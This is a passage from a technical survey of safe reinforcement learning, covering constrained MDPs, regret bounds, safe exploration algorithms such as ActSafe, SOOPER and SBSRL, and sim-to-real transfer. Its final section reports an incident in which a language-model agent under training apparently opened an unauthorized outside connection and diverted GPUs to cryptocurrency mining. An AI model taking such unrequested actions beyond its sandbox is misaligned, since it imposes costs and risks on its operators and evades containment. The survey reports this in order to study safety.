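If $f$ is 1, the agent must never switch the motor on, so an algorithm that guarantees safety with probability at least $1-\delta$ switches it on with probability at most $\delta$. While the motor is off, the agent observes the same things if $f$ is 0, so the probability is at most $\delta$ then too. But if $f$ is 0, full speed would have been safe, so the expected regret is at least $(1-\delta)T$, or 950,000 over a million rounds with $\delta=0.05$. Knowing that vibration is exactly proportional to speed does not help the agent, because zero is the only safe speed if $f$ is 1.

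Sridharan and Yoo prove a general version of this result. Suppose there is a set of safe actions with three properties:

- Even exact knowledge of the constraint's value for every action in the set would not certify any action outside it.
- The agent's safe seed lies inside the set.
- Every action in the set is worse than the best safe action by at least $c^*$.

Every algorithm that is safe in every round then has regret of at least $c^*T$. This applies to the crane that could not certify the ground beyond a narrow gap, if the best ground lies on the far side.

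This difficulty largely disappears if the only requirement is that the sum of the constraint's values over the run grows more slowly than $T$. Sridharan and Yoo show that the agent can then choose freely among all the actions that might be safe and get the same regret bound as an ordinary learner, if the constraint belongs to a class the agent can learn from limited data. In the example, the agent would run the motor at full speed for about 11 rounds and switch it off if $f$ turned out to be 1. The total excess vibration would be about 11, whereas an agent that had to be safe in every round could lose nearly a million in reward.

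### If only the returned policy must be safe

A constrained MDP is an MDP with a budget for expected total cost. Many results on how much data it takes to learn one concern the policy that the agent returns after learning. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) studies an agent that learns over episodes of $H$ steps, with rewards and costs between 0 and 1 per step. The returned policy's expected reward must be within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible within the budget. Relaxed feasibility allows the policy to exceed the budget by up to $\varepsilon$, while strict feasibility doesn't allow it to exceed the budget at all.

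For relaxed feasibility, their algorithm needs a number of episodes of order

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. This matches the lower bound for learning without any constraint, so safety in this sense costs no extra data, apart from constants and logarithms. For strict feasibility, the number is of order

$$\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}.$$

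Here $\zeta$ is the Slater constant, the margin by which the safest policy's expected cost stays below the budget. If the budget is 5 and that cost is 3, $\zeta$ is 2. A small value means few policies are safe.

Strict feasibility therefore takes $H^2/\zeta^2$ times as many episodes. For $H=20$ and $\zeta=2$, this ratio is $400/4=100$. With 10 states, 4 actions and $\varepsilon=1$, the number of episodes rises from 320,000 to 32 million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If $\zeta$ is only 0.2, the ratio is 10,000.

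The extra data pays for a safety margin. To make sure that the returned policy keeps to the budget $b$, the algorithm plans with a smaller budget, $b-\Delta$. An agent could save $\Delta$ by using the safest policy in a fraction $\Delta/\zeta$ of episodes and the best policy in the rest. It loses a reward of at most $H$ each time it uses the safest policy, so the smaller budget costs at most $H\Delta/\zeta$ on average. To keep this loss below $\varepsilon/2$, the algorithm sets

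$$\Delta = \frac{\zeta\varepsilon}{2H},$$

which is 0.05 in the example. It must then estimate costs to within about 0.05, whereas under relaxed feasibility it could accept an error of about 0.5. Ten times the accuracy requires 100 times the data.

No algorithm can avoid this factor in the worst case. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) proved the corresponding lower bound for discounted rewards and a learner with a simulator that can sample the result of any action in any state. Liu and colleagues apply the bound to an agent that has to reach each state by its own actions. This agent needs at least as much data as one with a simulator, because the simulator could generate the same episodes.

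These results do not guarantee that every learning episode is safe, even under strict feasibility. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues is optimistic about cost as well as reward. It subtracts a bonus from the cost of actions it has little data on, so it may go far over the budget in early episodes. It also returns a mixture policy, which follows one of the policies used during learning, picked at random for each run. If half of those policies cost 1 more than the budget and half cost 1 less, the mixture's expected cost equals the budget, but on average half of its runs use a policy that exceeds it.

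### Violations that cancel

Many analyses of constrained MDPs do limit violations during learning, but only their sum. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, explain why this can be misleading. Let $C_k$ be the expected cost of the policy that the agent uses in episode $k$, and $b$ the budget. The usual measure over $K$ episodes is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}(C_k-b),$$

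in which an episode below the budget makes up for one above it. They call this weak regret. If an agent alternates between policies that cost 1 more and 1 less than the budget, the sum is zero after every second episode. Over a million episodes, its policy is unsafe in half a million of them.

Strong regret counts only the violations:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max(0,\,C_k-b).$$

In the example it is 500,000.

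Common algorithms do alternate in this way. A primal-dual algorithm multiplies the cost by a weight, subtracts the product from the reward, and improves its policy on the result. It raises the weight when the policy is over budget and lowers it when the policy is under budget. The weight and the policy can keep overshooting, so that individual policies swing from one side of the budget to the other while their average approaches the best safe policy.

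Müller and colleagues dampen these swings by adding terms that favour more random policies and smaller Lagrange multipliers (the weights on constraint violations). In a simulated task with five states, the standard algorithm kept violating the constraint for as long as they ran it, while the new algorithm's swings died down, even though the standard algorithm scored better on weak regret.

They prove that the strong regret of their algorithm grows at most as $K^{0.93}$, while the standard algorithm's weak regret grows as $K^{0.5}$. Ignoring constants, these are about 380,000 and 1,000 for a million episodes, so the new guarantee is useful only for extremely long runs. Safety does not always require the larger exponent, since algorithms based on linear programming already achieve $K^{0.5}$ for strong regret, but they take more computation and are harder to use in large tasks.

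A bound on strong regret also limits the number of unsafe episodes. If strong regret is at most $\sqrt{K}$, the policy can exceed the budget by 0.1 or more in at most $\sqrt{K}/0.1$ episodes, which is 10,000 out of a million. This guarantees approximate safety in most episodes, but not all.

### Counting every unsafe step

Even strong regret lets safer steps offset a dangerous one in the same episode. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, therefore add up the violations at every step. Each state has an unknown danger between 0 and 1, and when the agent enters a state above the limit, the excess counts as a violation. The agent isn't given a safe seed, meaning a set of states known in advance to be safe.

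An algorithm with low regret in every MDP must commit some violations. If its expected regret is at most $HK/24$ in every MDP, then in some MDP its expected total violation is at least of order $\sqrt{ST}$, where $T=HK$ is the number of steps. Regret can be at most $HK$, so the theorem applies to any algorithm whose expected regret is always at most 1/24 of the maximum. An algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than $K$ in every MDP meets this condition once the run is long enough.

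The hardest states are those only slightly above the limit. If a state exceeds it by $g$, the agent needs about $1/g^2$ noisy measurements to detect this. Each visit adds $g$ to the total excess, so the state contributes about $1/g$, and $S$ such states contribute $S/g$. This sum grows as $g$ shrinks, until a run of $T$ steps is too short for all the measurements. That happens when $g$ is about $\sqrt{S/T}$, which gives a total of $\sqrt{ST}$. With 10 states and a million steps, $g$ is about 0.003 and the total is about 3,200.

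Their algorithm matches this rate, apart from a fixed term of order $S^2AH^2$ for unexpected transitions. If every unsafe state is clearly above the limit, the total violation stops growing with the length of the run.

Xiong and colleagues also separate the difficulty of safety from the ordinary difficulty of learning. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, they construct a set of MDPs in which an agent that ignores the constraint can keep its regret to order $T^{(1-\alpha)/2}$. Any agent whose expected violation is at most of order $T^{1-\alpha}$ has regret of order $\sqrt{HST}$ or more in at least one of these MDPs. With $\alpha=0.5$, a run 10,000 times longer multiplies the upper bound on regret by 10 for the agent that ignores the constraint, and the lower bound by 100 for the agent that limits its violations.

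### No unsafe step at all

An agent that must never take an unsafe step needs more information at the start. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, give the agent a policy known to be safe and a list of the states that can follow each action, but not the probabilities of those states. They model the transition probabilities and the danger of each transition as linear functions of $d$ known features.

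Without the list, they argue, no safe agent can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $T$. If the agent wrongly suspects that an action might lead to an unsafe state, it can never try that action, even if it is the best one. If the agent wrongly assumes that an unsafe state can't occur, it will eventually end up there.

With this knowledge, their algorithm is safe at every step and its regret grows as $\sqrt{K}$. The lower bound has the same form as the one for bandits:

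$$\max\left(dH\sqrt{K},\; \frac{H}{\Delta_c^2}\right).$$

The safety parameter $\Delta_c$ enters the bound in the same way as the safety gap. An episode brings a reward of at most $H$, so the second term is equivalent to losing all the reward from $1/\Delta_c^2$ episodes, or 10,000 episodes when $\Delta_c=0.01$, ignoring constants. The algorithm's regret is larger than the first term by a factor of about $H^2\sqrt{d}/\Delta_c$, so Shi and colleagues do not settle exactly how much reward an agent must give up to stay safe.

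### Which definitions make learning harder?

Measured in episodes, learning is provably no harder than without a safety constraint if the returned policy may slightly exceed its budget, but provably harder, by a factor that depends on the Slater constant, if it may not. When the limit is on total violations during learning, regret still grows as $\sqrt{K}$, even if safe episodes can't offset unsafe ones, but the agent still commits some violations. The most demanding definition, safety at every step, adds overhead that grows with the inverse square of the safety gap, and if safe actions reveal nothing about better ones, no amount of data is enough.

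All these comparisons assume that an agent can carry on after a violation. In a bandit, an unsafe choice doesn't prevent the agent from choosing again in the next round, and in an episodic MDP the agent goes back to a starting state after $H$ steps. An agent that ignores the constraint can therefore take a dangerous measurement and use the result. In a world with traps, it may get stuck before it can use the result, so safety can reduce the amount of data needed, as it did for the simulated rovers on Mars.

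## What do current algorithms prove, and how safe are they in experiments?

Many recent algorithms combine ideas from the earlier sections. The agent learns a model of how its surroundings respond and tracks the model's uncertainty. It seeks out situations where the model is uncertain, but follows only policies that would be safe even in the worst case consistent with the data. Researchers have proved that idealized versions of these algorithms keep every episode of learning safe with high probability. The proofs do not cover the versions that control simulated humanoids and real cars, which use neural networks. In tests, these versions violate their constraints far less than ordinary algorithms, and often not at all, but most of the constraints limit only an average cost.

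### Many plausible models, one safe policy

Three of these algorithms, ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL, come from overlapping teams at ETH Zurich and address nearly the same task. The agent learns over a series of episodes and returns to a starting state after each one. An unknown function $f$, plus Gaussian noise, determines the next state. In every episode, the expected total cost $J_c(\pi,f)$ of the agent's policy $\pi$ must not exceed a budget $d$.

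Since the agent doesn't know $f$, it keeps a set $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that are consistent with its data. It accepts a policy only if

$$\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}} J_c(\pi,f) \le d.$$

Suppose a car has a cost budget of 15, and four plausible models predict that a new policy will have a cost of 4, 6, 7 and 19. The average is 9, but the agent rejects the policy because the highest prediction exceeds the budget. It can accept the policy later if new data rule out the model that predicted 19. As with SafeOpt, an agent that only pursues reward might never collect such data. The three algorithms differ mainly in how they make the agent collect the data and how they estimate the highest plausible cost.

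### ActSafe: explore first, then pursue reward

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) divides learning into two stages. In the expansion stage, the agent ignores the task's reward. It chooses only from policies it has certified as safe, and follows the one whose predicted path passes through the most uncertainty. After a set number of episodes, it starts to pursue reward, still within the safety constraint.

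In the idealized algorithm, the agent certifies a new policy as safe if that policy is close enough to a certified one. If the cost limit is 25 and a certified policy's cost is at most 18 under any plausible model, every policy within a distance of 7 is also safe. New data may lower the bound from 18 to 12, which extends the distance to 13. The agent therefore enlarges the certified set by reducing its uncertainty about policies it already knows to be safe.

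The theorem requires a safe starting policy, Gaussian noise, and the usual regularity assumptions, including a known bound on the norm of $f$. Under these conditions, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every episode stays within the budget. The final policy's reward is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best that the agent could reach from its starting policy in a given number of expansions. The number of episodes needed grows as $T^6/\varepsilon^2$, where $T$ is the length of an episode. For 1,000 steps with a reward of at most 1 each, and $\varepsilon$ set to 10 percent of the maximum total reward, this is $10^{14}$ episodes before any other factors.

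The measure of distance between policies is just as strict. Suppose two policies differ by 0.001 in every action, the Lipschitz constants and the highest cost per step are 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 1,000 steps, the formula puts the policies about 10,000 apart, although no episode's total cost can exceed 1,000. As and colleagues acknowledge that the idealized algorithm is difficult to implement. Their practical version estimates the worst plausible cost of each policy directly.

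The first experiments tested ActSafe with Gaussian process models on two small simulated tasks, a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart (CartPole), for ten episodes each. ActSafe incurred no cost while it learned. A version that planned with only the average model and OPAX, an explorer without a safety rule, both incurred costs but ended with higher rewards than ActSafe. For the pendulum, the budget was zero and any angular speed above 6 counted as a cost. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to this case, because Gaussian noise can produce arbitrarily large pushes, so no policy has an expected cost of exactly zero.

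For larger tasks, As and colleagues used a version of ActSafe with neural networks that learn from camera images. The agent first collected data for 200,000 steps with no penalty for unsafe behaviour, then had to keep to a safety budget of 25 per 1,000 steps. It violated this budget much less than earlier methods, though one of them, LAMBDA, earned slightly more reward. In three tasks where rewards were rare, ActSafe exceeded the budget only once. It also used a ready-made walking policy to guide a simulated humanoid between poles, with far fewer violations than OPAX.

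In one version of the CartPole task, caution made learning faster. ActSafe solved the task after exploring for a million steps, whereas OPAX needed 1.25 million. According to As and colleagues, OPAX took longer because it also explored unsafe states, which contained nothing useful for the task.

### SOOPER: keep enough budget for a cautious policy

ActSafe may earn very little reward during its expansion stage. SOOPER, an algorithm by Wendl and colleagues, has no such stage. It starts with a prior policy trained in a simulator or on recorded data to be safe, even if it performs poorly. This policy must satisfy the constraint under every model the agent considers plausible at the start.

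In each episode, the agent pursues the task with a second policy and keeps the prior policy in reserve. Before it takes an action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, it checks that

$$\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^\tau c_\tau + \gamma^t Q(s_t,a_t) < d.$$

The sum is the discounted cost so far. $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes the action and then follows the prior policy. Suppose the budget is 15, the agent has incurred a cost of 6, and there is no discounting. If $Q$ is 5, the expected total is 11 and the agent takes the action. If $Q$ is 10, the total would be 16, so the prior policy takes over.

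The agent practises in its learned model, where a simulated episode ends when the prior policy would take over. The agent then receives the lowest reward that the prior policy could plausibly earn from that point. If that reward is 40, the agent benefits from continuing on its own only if it can safely earn more than 40. It also receives a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, so it explores, enlarges the set of safe policies and pursues reward at the same time.

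Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode satisfies the constraint. They also bound the total regret over $N$ episodes by an expression of order

$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the most information that the data could reveal about $f$. Unlike ActSafe's guarantee, this one limits the reward lost throughout learning. But the high power of $\Gamma$ makes it weak. With a million episodes and constants dropped, the bound is below a million only if $\Gamma$ is less than about 7.

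A neural network version of SOOPER met the constraint throughout learning in all five simulated tasks tested, including a walking humanoid. In these tasks, the agent had trained its prior policy under different physics. SOOPER's reward at least matched that of every other method that also met the constraint.

A real remote-controlled race car also learned with SOOPER, choosing an action 60 times a second. It started with a prior policy from a simulator and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five runs, it ended with about twice the prior policy's reward and met the constraint throughout. The experiment also worked with a prior policy trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving.

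The prior policy also speeds up learning. In a navigation task where the goal had become smaller, Wendl and colleagues replaced the prior policy with a simple rule that braked whenever the agent's own policy seemed unsafe but didn't guide the agent towards the goal. The agent still met the constraint but learned more slowly.

### SBSRL: test every policy on sampled models

No practical method can find the worst model in an infinite set. ActSafe approximates the maximum with a heuristic, and SOOPER replaces it with a penalty for uncertainty. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a finite number of sampled models instead. Their algorithm, SBSRL, works as follows:

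1. Before learning, the agent draws $M$ random functions from a Gaussian process that represents its prior knowledge.
2. After each episode, it adjusts any function that has left the confidence intervals, moving its values to the nearest edge.
3. It chooses the policy with the highest predicted reward that satisfies a slightly reduced budget under all $M$ functions. The policy's path must also pass through a minimum amount of uncertainty.
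4. When no safe policy passes through that much uncertainty, the agent stops exploring and returns the safe policy with the highest predicted reward.

If the policy with the highest reward is already informative enough, the minimum in step 3 has no effect. On the pendulum, SBSRL found a good policy faster than two versions of ActSafe that explored for the first three or five episodes.

The proof relies on at least one sampled function lying within a small distance $\zeta$ of the true one. If a policy is safe under that function with enough margin, it is also safe in reality. The agent therefore reduces its budget by

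$$\Delta = \frac{\zeta\sqrt{k}\,T^2 C_{\max}}{\sigma},$$

where $k$ is the number of state variables, $C_{\max}$ the highest cost per step and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. To have such a function among its samples with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent needs

$$M \ge \frac{\log\delta}{\log\big(1-e^{-k(B^2/2+\phi(\zeta))}\big)}.$$

$B$ is the bound on the norm of the difference between $f$ and the agent's first estimate, and $\phi(\zeta)$ grows as $\zeta$ shrinks.

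These conditions are very hard to meet. With four state variables, $\sigma=0.1$, a cost of at most 1 per step and 100 steps, a budget reduction of 0.5 requires a $\zeta$ of 0.0000025. Even if $\phi(\zeta)$ were zero, the agent would need about 8,900 samples for $B=2$ and $\delta=0.05$, or 3.6 million with seven state variables. The true number is far larger, because a random function almost never comes that close to the right one.

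If the conditions hold, SBSRL is safe in every episode with probability at least $1-2\delta$. It also stops after a finite number of episodes and returns a policy close to the best one connected to its starting policies.

Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer samples are enough in practice. With 30 samples, SBSRL satisfied the constraint in every episode of the pendulum and CartPole tasks, with five runs each. When they enforced the constraint only on the average model, the agent violated it in both tasks. The main experiments used a faster sampling method that the theorem does not cover, which draws a new prediction at every step. The method in the theorem also produced no violations. A third method, which draws new functions after every episode, had small violations on CartPole. The reported averages match a single bad run out of five, which exceeded the budget of 1.5 by about 0.13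 in its worst trial.

They also tested a neural network version with only five models. On five simulated tasks, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot, it met the constraint in every episode of 25 runs per task. It then learned to drive the same kind of race car used in the SOOPER experiments, starting from 25,000 recorded steps of safe driving. In three runs of 75 episodes, it improved on its starting policy and stayed within the budget. The budget limited the energy lost in collisions but allowed light contact with the tyres, so staying within it did not mean that the car never hit anything.

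### Filters that correct single actions

A safety filter lets the task policy propose any action and changes only the unsafe ones. If the policy proposes a throttle of 0.8 and only values up to 0.3 are safe, the filter applies 0.3. According to As and colleagues, a filter can be added to any learning algorithm, but it can make exploration arbitrarily poor because it only prevents harm and does not direct the agent towards useful data.

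Engineers usually derive filters from detailed knowledge of a system. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, describe an algorithm, Dyna-SAuR, that learns its filter from data. It needs only a definition of failure and a set of recorded steps, without a safe policy or a known model. It repeats a cycle:

1. The agent trains an ensemble of neural networks to predict its next state, and treats the model as reliable where the networks agree closely enough.
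2. In simulated runs with this model, it trains a filter to avoid both failures and unreliable regions.
3. It trains the task policy behind the filter, partly in the real environment, and adds the new data to its records.

As the reliable region grows, the filter can allow more actions.

The filter separates allowed from forbidden actions with a straight boundary. In CartPole, where the only action is a push between −1 (left) and 1 (right), the filter outputs a number $u$. Its sign determines which side of the boundary is allowed, and a larger size allows fewer pushes. For positive $u$, the agent must choose a push of at least $2u-1$. With $u=0.25$ it can choose any push of at least −0.5, but with $u=0.9$ it must push right with a force of at least 0.8. A small penalty on the size of $u$ discourages unnecessary restrictions.

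During training, the filter earns 1 for each step in the safe, reliable region and loses $1/(1-\gamma)$ on leaving it. Eisele and colleagues prove that if $Q$ is the filter's expected discounted reward, the expected time to failure is at least

$$\log_\gamma\!\left(\frac{1-(1-\gamma)Q}{2}\right).$$

For $\gamma=0.99$, a value of 50 guarantees an average of at least 138 steps, and a value of 90 at least 298. These guarantees apply to the true $Q$ in the learned model, but the agent only has an estimate of $Q$. Eisele and colleagues also acknowledge that safety carries over to the environment only as far as the model is accurate.

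Eisele and colleagues ran Dyna-SAuR ten times on each of two tasks. In a difficult version of CartPole, the cart had to reach a goal near the end of its track without leaving the track or letting the pole tilt more than 24 degrees. Dyna-SAuR failed at most once per run. The other task was Walker, a simulated two-legged robot with 17 state variables and six motors. On both tasks, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than any of the three other methods, though for Walker they report the number of failures only on a logarithmic graph. Among the methods with a safety mechanism, Dyna-SAuR earned the most reward on CartPole and about as much as the best on Walker.

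These counts leave out the initial data, which took 30,000 steps for CartPole and 4 million for Walker. Eisele and colleagues collected this data without safety constraints, using a controller that kept the system roughly stable but took a random action every second step. The other methods also had this many steps before counting began. Walker needs so much more data because the filter requires evidence that the model is accurate for a large share of all combinations of six motor commands.

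### What each algorithm needs and what it achieved

| Algorithm | Needed beforehand | Resets | Safety condition | Largest systems tested | Violations while learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActSafe | A safe policy, or 200,000 steps without safety | Yes | Expected total cost per episode | Simulated humanoid with a ready-made walking policy | None with Gaussian processes, some with neural networks |
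| SOOPER | A safe policy from a simulator or recorded data | Yes | Expected total cost per episode | Simulated humanoid, real race car | None reported |
| SBSRL | A rough model that is enough to certify one safe policy | Yes | Expected total cost per episode | Simulated humanoid, real race car | None, except with one sampling method |
| Dyna-SAuR | A definition of failure and 30,000 to 4 million recorded steps | Yes | No failure at any step, without a proof | Simulated two-legged robot | At most one per run on CartPole, total not stated for Walker |

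For Dyna-SAuR, each fall or crash counts as a failure, whereas the other three algorithms can count as "safe" even if an episode includes some unsafe steps. In SOOPER's simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues usually averaged the cost over 128 trials of each policy, so individual trials could exceed the budget. Like Vignola and colleagues, they leave constraints on individual states and learning without resets to future work. SageMPC and Safe Stochastic Explorer, which check whether the agent can get back, handle constraints on individual states, but researchers have mainly tested them on simpler systems.

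### Do the proofs cover the neural networks?

Like SafeOpt's proof, these proofs require calibrated uncertainty, meaning confidence intervals that contain the true function. A Gaussian process can provide these intervals, but it becomes too slow with a lot of data. For large tasks, all four algorithms therefore use an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained separately on the same task. The agent measures its uncertainty by how much their predictions differ.

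Disagreement can be small even when every network is wrong. Suppose five networks trained on data from dry roads all predict that a car will stop in 2.0 to 2.1 metres. If the road is wet and the car needs 4 metres, a plan that is safe under all five predictions can still end in a crash.

Vignola and colleagues state that their neural network version "does not inherit the GP theorems", because nothing guarantees that any of its five networks is close to the truth. As and colleagues call their large-scale version a heuristic application of the principles behind the theorem. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets margins of error from past errors, can provide guarantees for neural networks too, but Vignola and colleagues note that these typically come only after the fact.

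Besides the networks, the experiments differ from the theory in how they set the amount of pessimism. To make the estimated cost pessimistic, ActSafe and SOOPER add a multiple of the model's uncertainty to the cost of each step. SOOPER's theorem gives a formula for this multiple, which comes to about 7,200 with seven state variables, $\gamma=0.99$, noise of 0.1, costs of at most 1 and intervals extending only two standard deviations to each side. An uncertainty of 0.001 would then add 7.2 to the cost of a step, so the agent could hardly ever leave its prior policy. As and colleagues instead treat the multiple as a setting to tune. Wendl and colleagues tried several values on one task and found that larger ones made the agent meet the constraint more consistently but earn less reward.

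Eisele and colleagues tested part of this gap directly. They compared the true physics with five successive models from one CartPole run, using about 420,000 state-action pairs for each model. Wherever the networks agreed closely enough for the agent to trust them, the error in the predicted next state was below 0.01. The region the agent trusted was also smaller than the region where the model was accurate, so the agent was more cautious than it needed to be. However, the test covered only single steps, while the filter learns from long simulated runs in which errors can add up. The paper does not report the same test for Walker, where an ensemble is more likely to be wrong.

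Vignola and colleagues varied the number of networks on CartPole. Five were enough to stay safe, and using more increased the margin but slightly reduced reward. Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER with noise that its theorem does not cover, randomly changing each action by up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. SOOPER still met the constraint on all five tasks.

These experiments have too few runs to show that violations are rare enough for a system where a single violation would be a disaster. If an algorithm has no violations in five independent runs, the true share of runs with a violation could be as high as 45 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. With 25 independent runs and no violations, that limit falls to 11 percent, but SBSRL's 25 runs per task were not fully independent because they shared initial data.

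The initial data also replace the proofs' assumption that the agent starts with a safe policy and a calibrated model. As and colleagues consider safety impractical for a neural network with random initial weights and no other knowledge, so their agent spends its first 200,000 steps in a setting where unsafe behaviour has no consequences. A robot that could destroy itself during those steps could not take them in its real environment.

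## Can the agent explore in a simulator or sandbox instead?

A robot can take 200,000 careless steps in a simulator without breaking anything real, even if those steps would be too dangerous in its real environment. Most reinforcement learning already happens in simulators. This removes the danger only if the simulator is accurate about whatever could do damage and the agent's actions have no effect outside the simulator.

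### What a reset changes

A simulator can return the agent to its starting point after any mistake. If the agent can reset from every state, no state is a trap, and all the states it can reach form a communicating MDP. Suppose the rover needs at most 30 steps on average to get from its start to any square, and a reset takes one step. The diameter is then at most 31, so the regret bounds apply again, although they guaranteed nothing in a world with a pit. In the Heaven or Hell problem, the agent can learn which action leads to Heaven by trying one and then resetting.

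Simulated experience is also quick to collect. In *SPiDR*, As, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained policies for 200 million steps in under an hour on one graphics card. A real race car that chooses 60 actions a second would have to drive nonstop for about 39 days to collect as much data. Tangri and Calliess (2026) write in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* that engineers rarely train policies for high-stakes systems in the environment where they will use them.

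The simulator doesn't need an accurate map of the real terrain. If it generates thousands of random terrains, a rover with a memory can fall into simulated pits until it learns to look from the ledge before descending. It can then apply this habit on unmapped ground.

Developers train language-model agents, which use tools and run commands on a computer, in a similar way. Each agent works in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how Alibaba researchers trained an agent called ROME on more than a million recorded runs. Their system can operate tens of thousands of sandboxes at once and reset each of them, and any damage an agent does to its files should stay inside its own sandbox. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes DeepSeek's platform, which can save a sandbox as a snapshot and restore it later as a new one. Because sandboxes can be reset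 or restored, an agent can delete everything in its sandbox during one run without affecting the next.

### How an inaccurate simulator makes a safe policy unsafe

Suppose a simulated car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and the agent is trained to drive as fast as possible towards a wall that comes into view 25 metres ahead. The highest speed from which it can stop in time is 20 metres per second, so a well-trained policy drives at that speed. If the real brakes manage only 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 33 metres to stop and hits the wall at 10 metres per second. The policy was safe in the simulator, but training for speed had removed any margin for error. If the real brakes had been stronger than the simulated ones, the car would only have driven more slowly than necessary.

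Some simulator error is unavoidable. *SILO* (2026), a paper on robots that handle cables, lists three sources: approximate physics, numerical solvers that stop at a finite tolerance, and simulated motor controllers that behave differently from real ones. Even with perfect physics, the other two would remain. The policy adapts to all three during training.

As and colleagues bound the effect on safety. If $C_{\text{sim}}$ is a policy's expected discounted cost in simulation, its real cost satisfies

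$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \le C_{\text{sim}}(\pi) + \frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\bar D(\pi).$$

$\bar D$ is the average distance between the simulated and real outcomes of a step, along the paths the policy takes in simulation. $L_C$ limits how much the future cost can change per unit of distance between states. With $\gamma=0.99$, $L_C=10$ and $\bar D=0.005$, the last term is about 5. A policy with a simulated cost of 22 could therefore have a real cost of almost 27, which would exceed a budget of 25.

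Engineers commonly use domain randomization to reduce this risk. They train the policy in many versions of the simulator, with different values for friction, mass and other properties, hoping that reality resembles one of them. But the usual constraint limits only the average cost over these versions, and the real world may resemble a version where the policy's cost is far above the limit.

SPiDR adds a penalty to the cost wherever the simulator versions predict different outcomes, so the policy learns to avoid those situations. As and colleagues tested each policy in five trials on a remote-controlled race car and ten on a four-legged robot. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization met the safety limit in simulation but far exceeded it on both machines, while SPiDR's policies met it on both. The four-legged robot never fell with SPiDR, but with RAMU, an earlier method designed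 to be robust, it followed its commands in only 12 percent of trials and fell in the rest.

The theorem behind SPiDR requires the penalty to be at least as large as the effect of the true mismatch, which engineers can estimate only with data from the real system. The practical version instead measures how much simulators disagree, but simulators, like the neural networks in an ensemble, can all make the same wrong prediction.

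### Does safety transfer as well as skill?

A policy that moves from a simulator to real hardware can still do its task but become unsafe. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) gives the example of a robot that still places objects accurately but presses harder than it should.

*MANIGUARD* (2026) measured how well simulation predicts a robot arm's success rate and its rate of safety violations. It tested three policies in twelve combinations of policy and setting, with 30 attempts per combination in simulation and 30 on a physical arm. The correlation between simulated and real rates was 0.91 for success but only 0.09 for safety violations. With only twelve data points, the true correlation for violations could be moderate, but this is very weak support for estimating the real violation rate from the simulated one. The kinds of violation did carry over to the physical arm. For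 example, one policy opened a drawer only after knocking over the object in front of it, both in simulation and in reality.

A cautious policy can remain about as safe on a real robot as it was in simulation. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, a 2026 paper on a wheeled robot, the success rate fell from 98.3 percent in simulation to 90.0 percent over 500 real trials, but the safety rate barely changed, from 99.1 to 99.2 percent. The laboratory matched the simulated layout, and training had penalized the worst outcomes rather than the average, which gave the policy a safety margin. A safety rate of 99.2 percent still means about four unsafe trials in 500.

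Tangri and Calliess propose a test that doesn't depend on the simulator's accuracy. A policy already known to be safe runs in the real environment, and its recorded data are used to estimate what a new policy from the simulator would cost there. The estimate multiplies each recorded cost by a weight,

$$\rho_{0:t} = \prod_{i=0}^{t} \frac{\tilde\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)},$$

where $\pi$ is the safe policy and $\tilde\pi$ the new one. If the new policy would have been twice as likely to take the recorded actions, their cost counts double. The simulator's transition model doesn't appear in the formula, so its errors can't make the estimate wrong. They can only produce poor candidates, which fail the test or need more real data to pass it.

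The agent may use the new policy once a high-confidence upper bound on its cost is within the limit. To test an unlimited number of policies, Tangri and Calliess divide a fixed risk of error among the tests. In the simplest version, they split a total risk of 5 percent into 2.5 percent for the first test, 0.83 percent for the second, 0.42 percent for the third and so on, so the sum never exceeds 5 percent.

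This has the same limits as exploring from a safe seed. The test can't assess an action that the safe policy never takes. It also needs a known upper limit on the weights, which can grow quickly. If the new policy is 1.2 times as likely as the safe policy to take each recorded action, the weight is about 6 after ten steps and about 83 million after a hundred. The new policy therefore has to stay close to the safe policy, however freely the agent explored in the simulator.

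### When actions get out of the sandbox

A simulated rover's actions affect only the simulation, but a language-model agent in a sandbox runs real commands on a real machine, which often has some connection to others. If the agent reaches another machine through that connection, resetting the sandbox won't undo what it does there.

*Let It Flow* reports that while Alibaba's researchers were training an agent called ROME, a firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. When they compared the alert times with their training records, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the actions itself. It had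 opened an unauthorized connection to an outside computer and diverted graphics processors to mining. Neither action was requested or needed for any task. The paper lists lost computing power, higher costs, and legal and reputational risk, all of which fell on the company itself.

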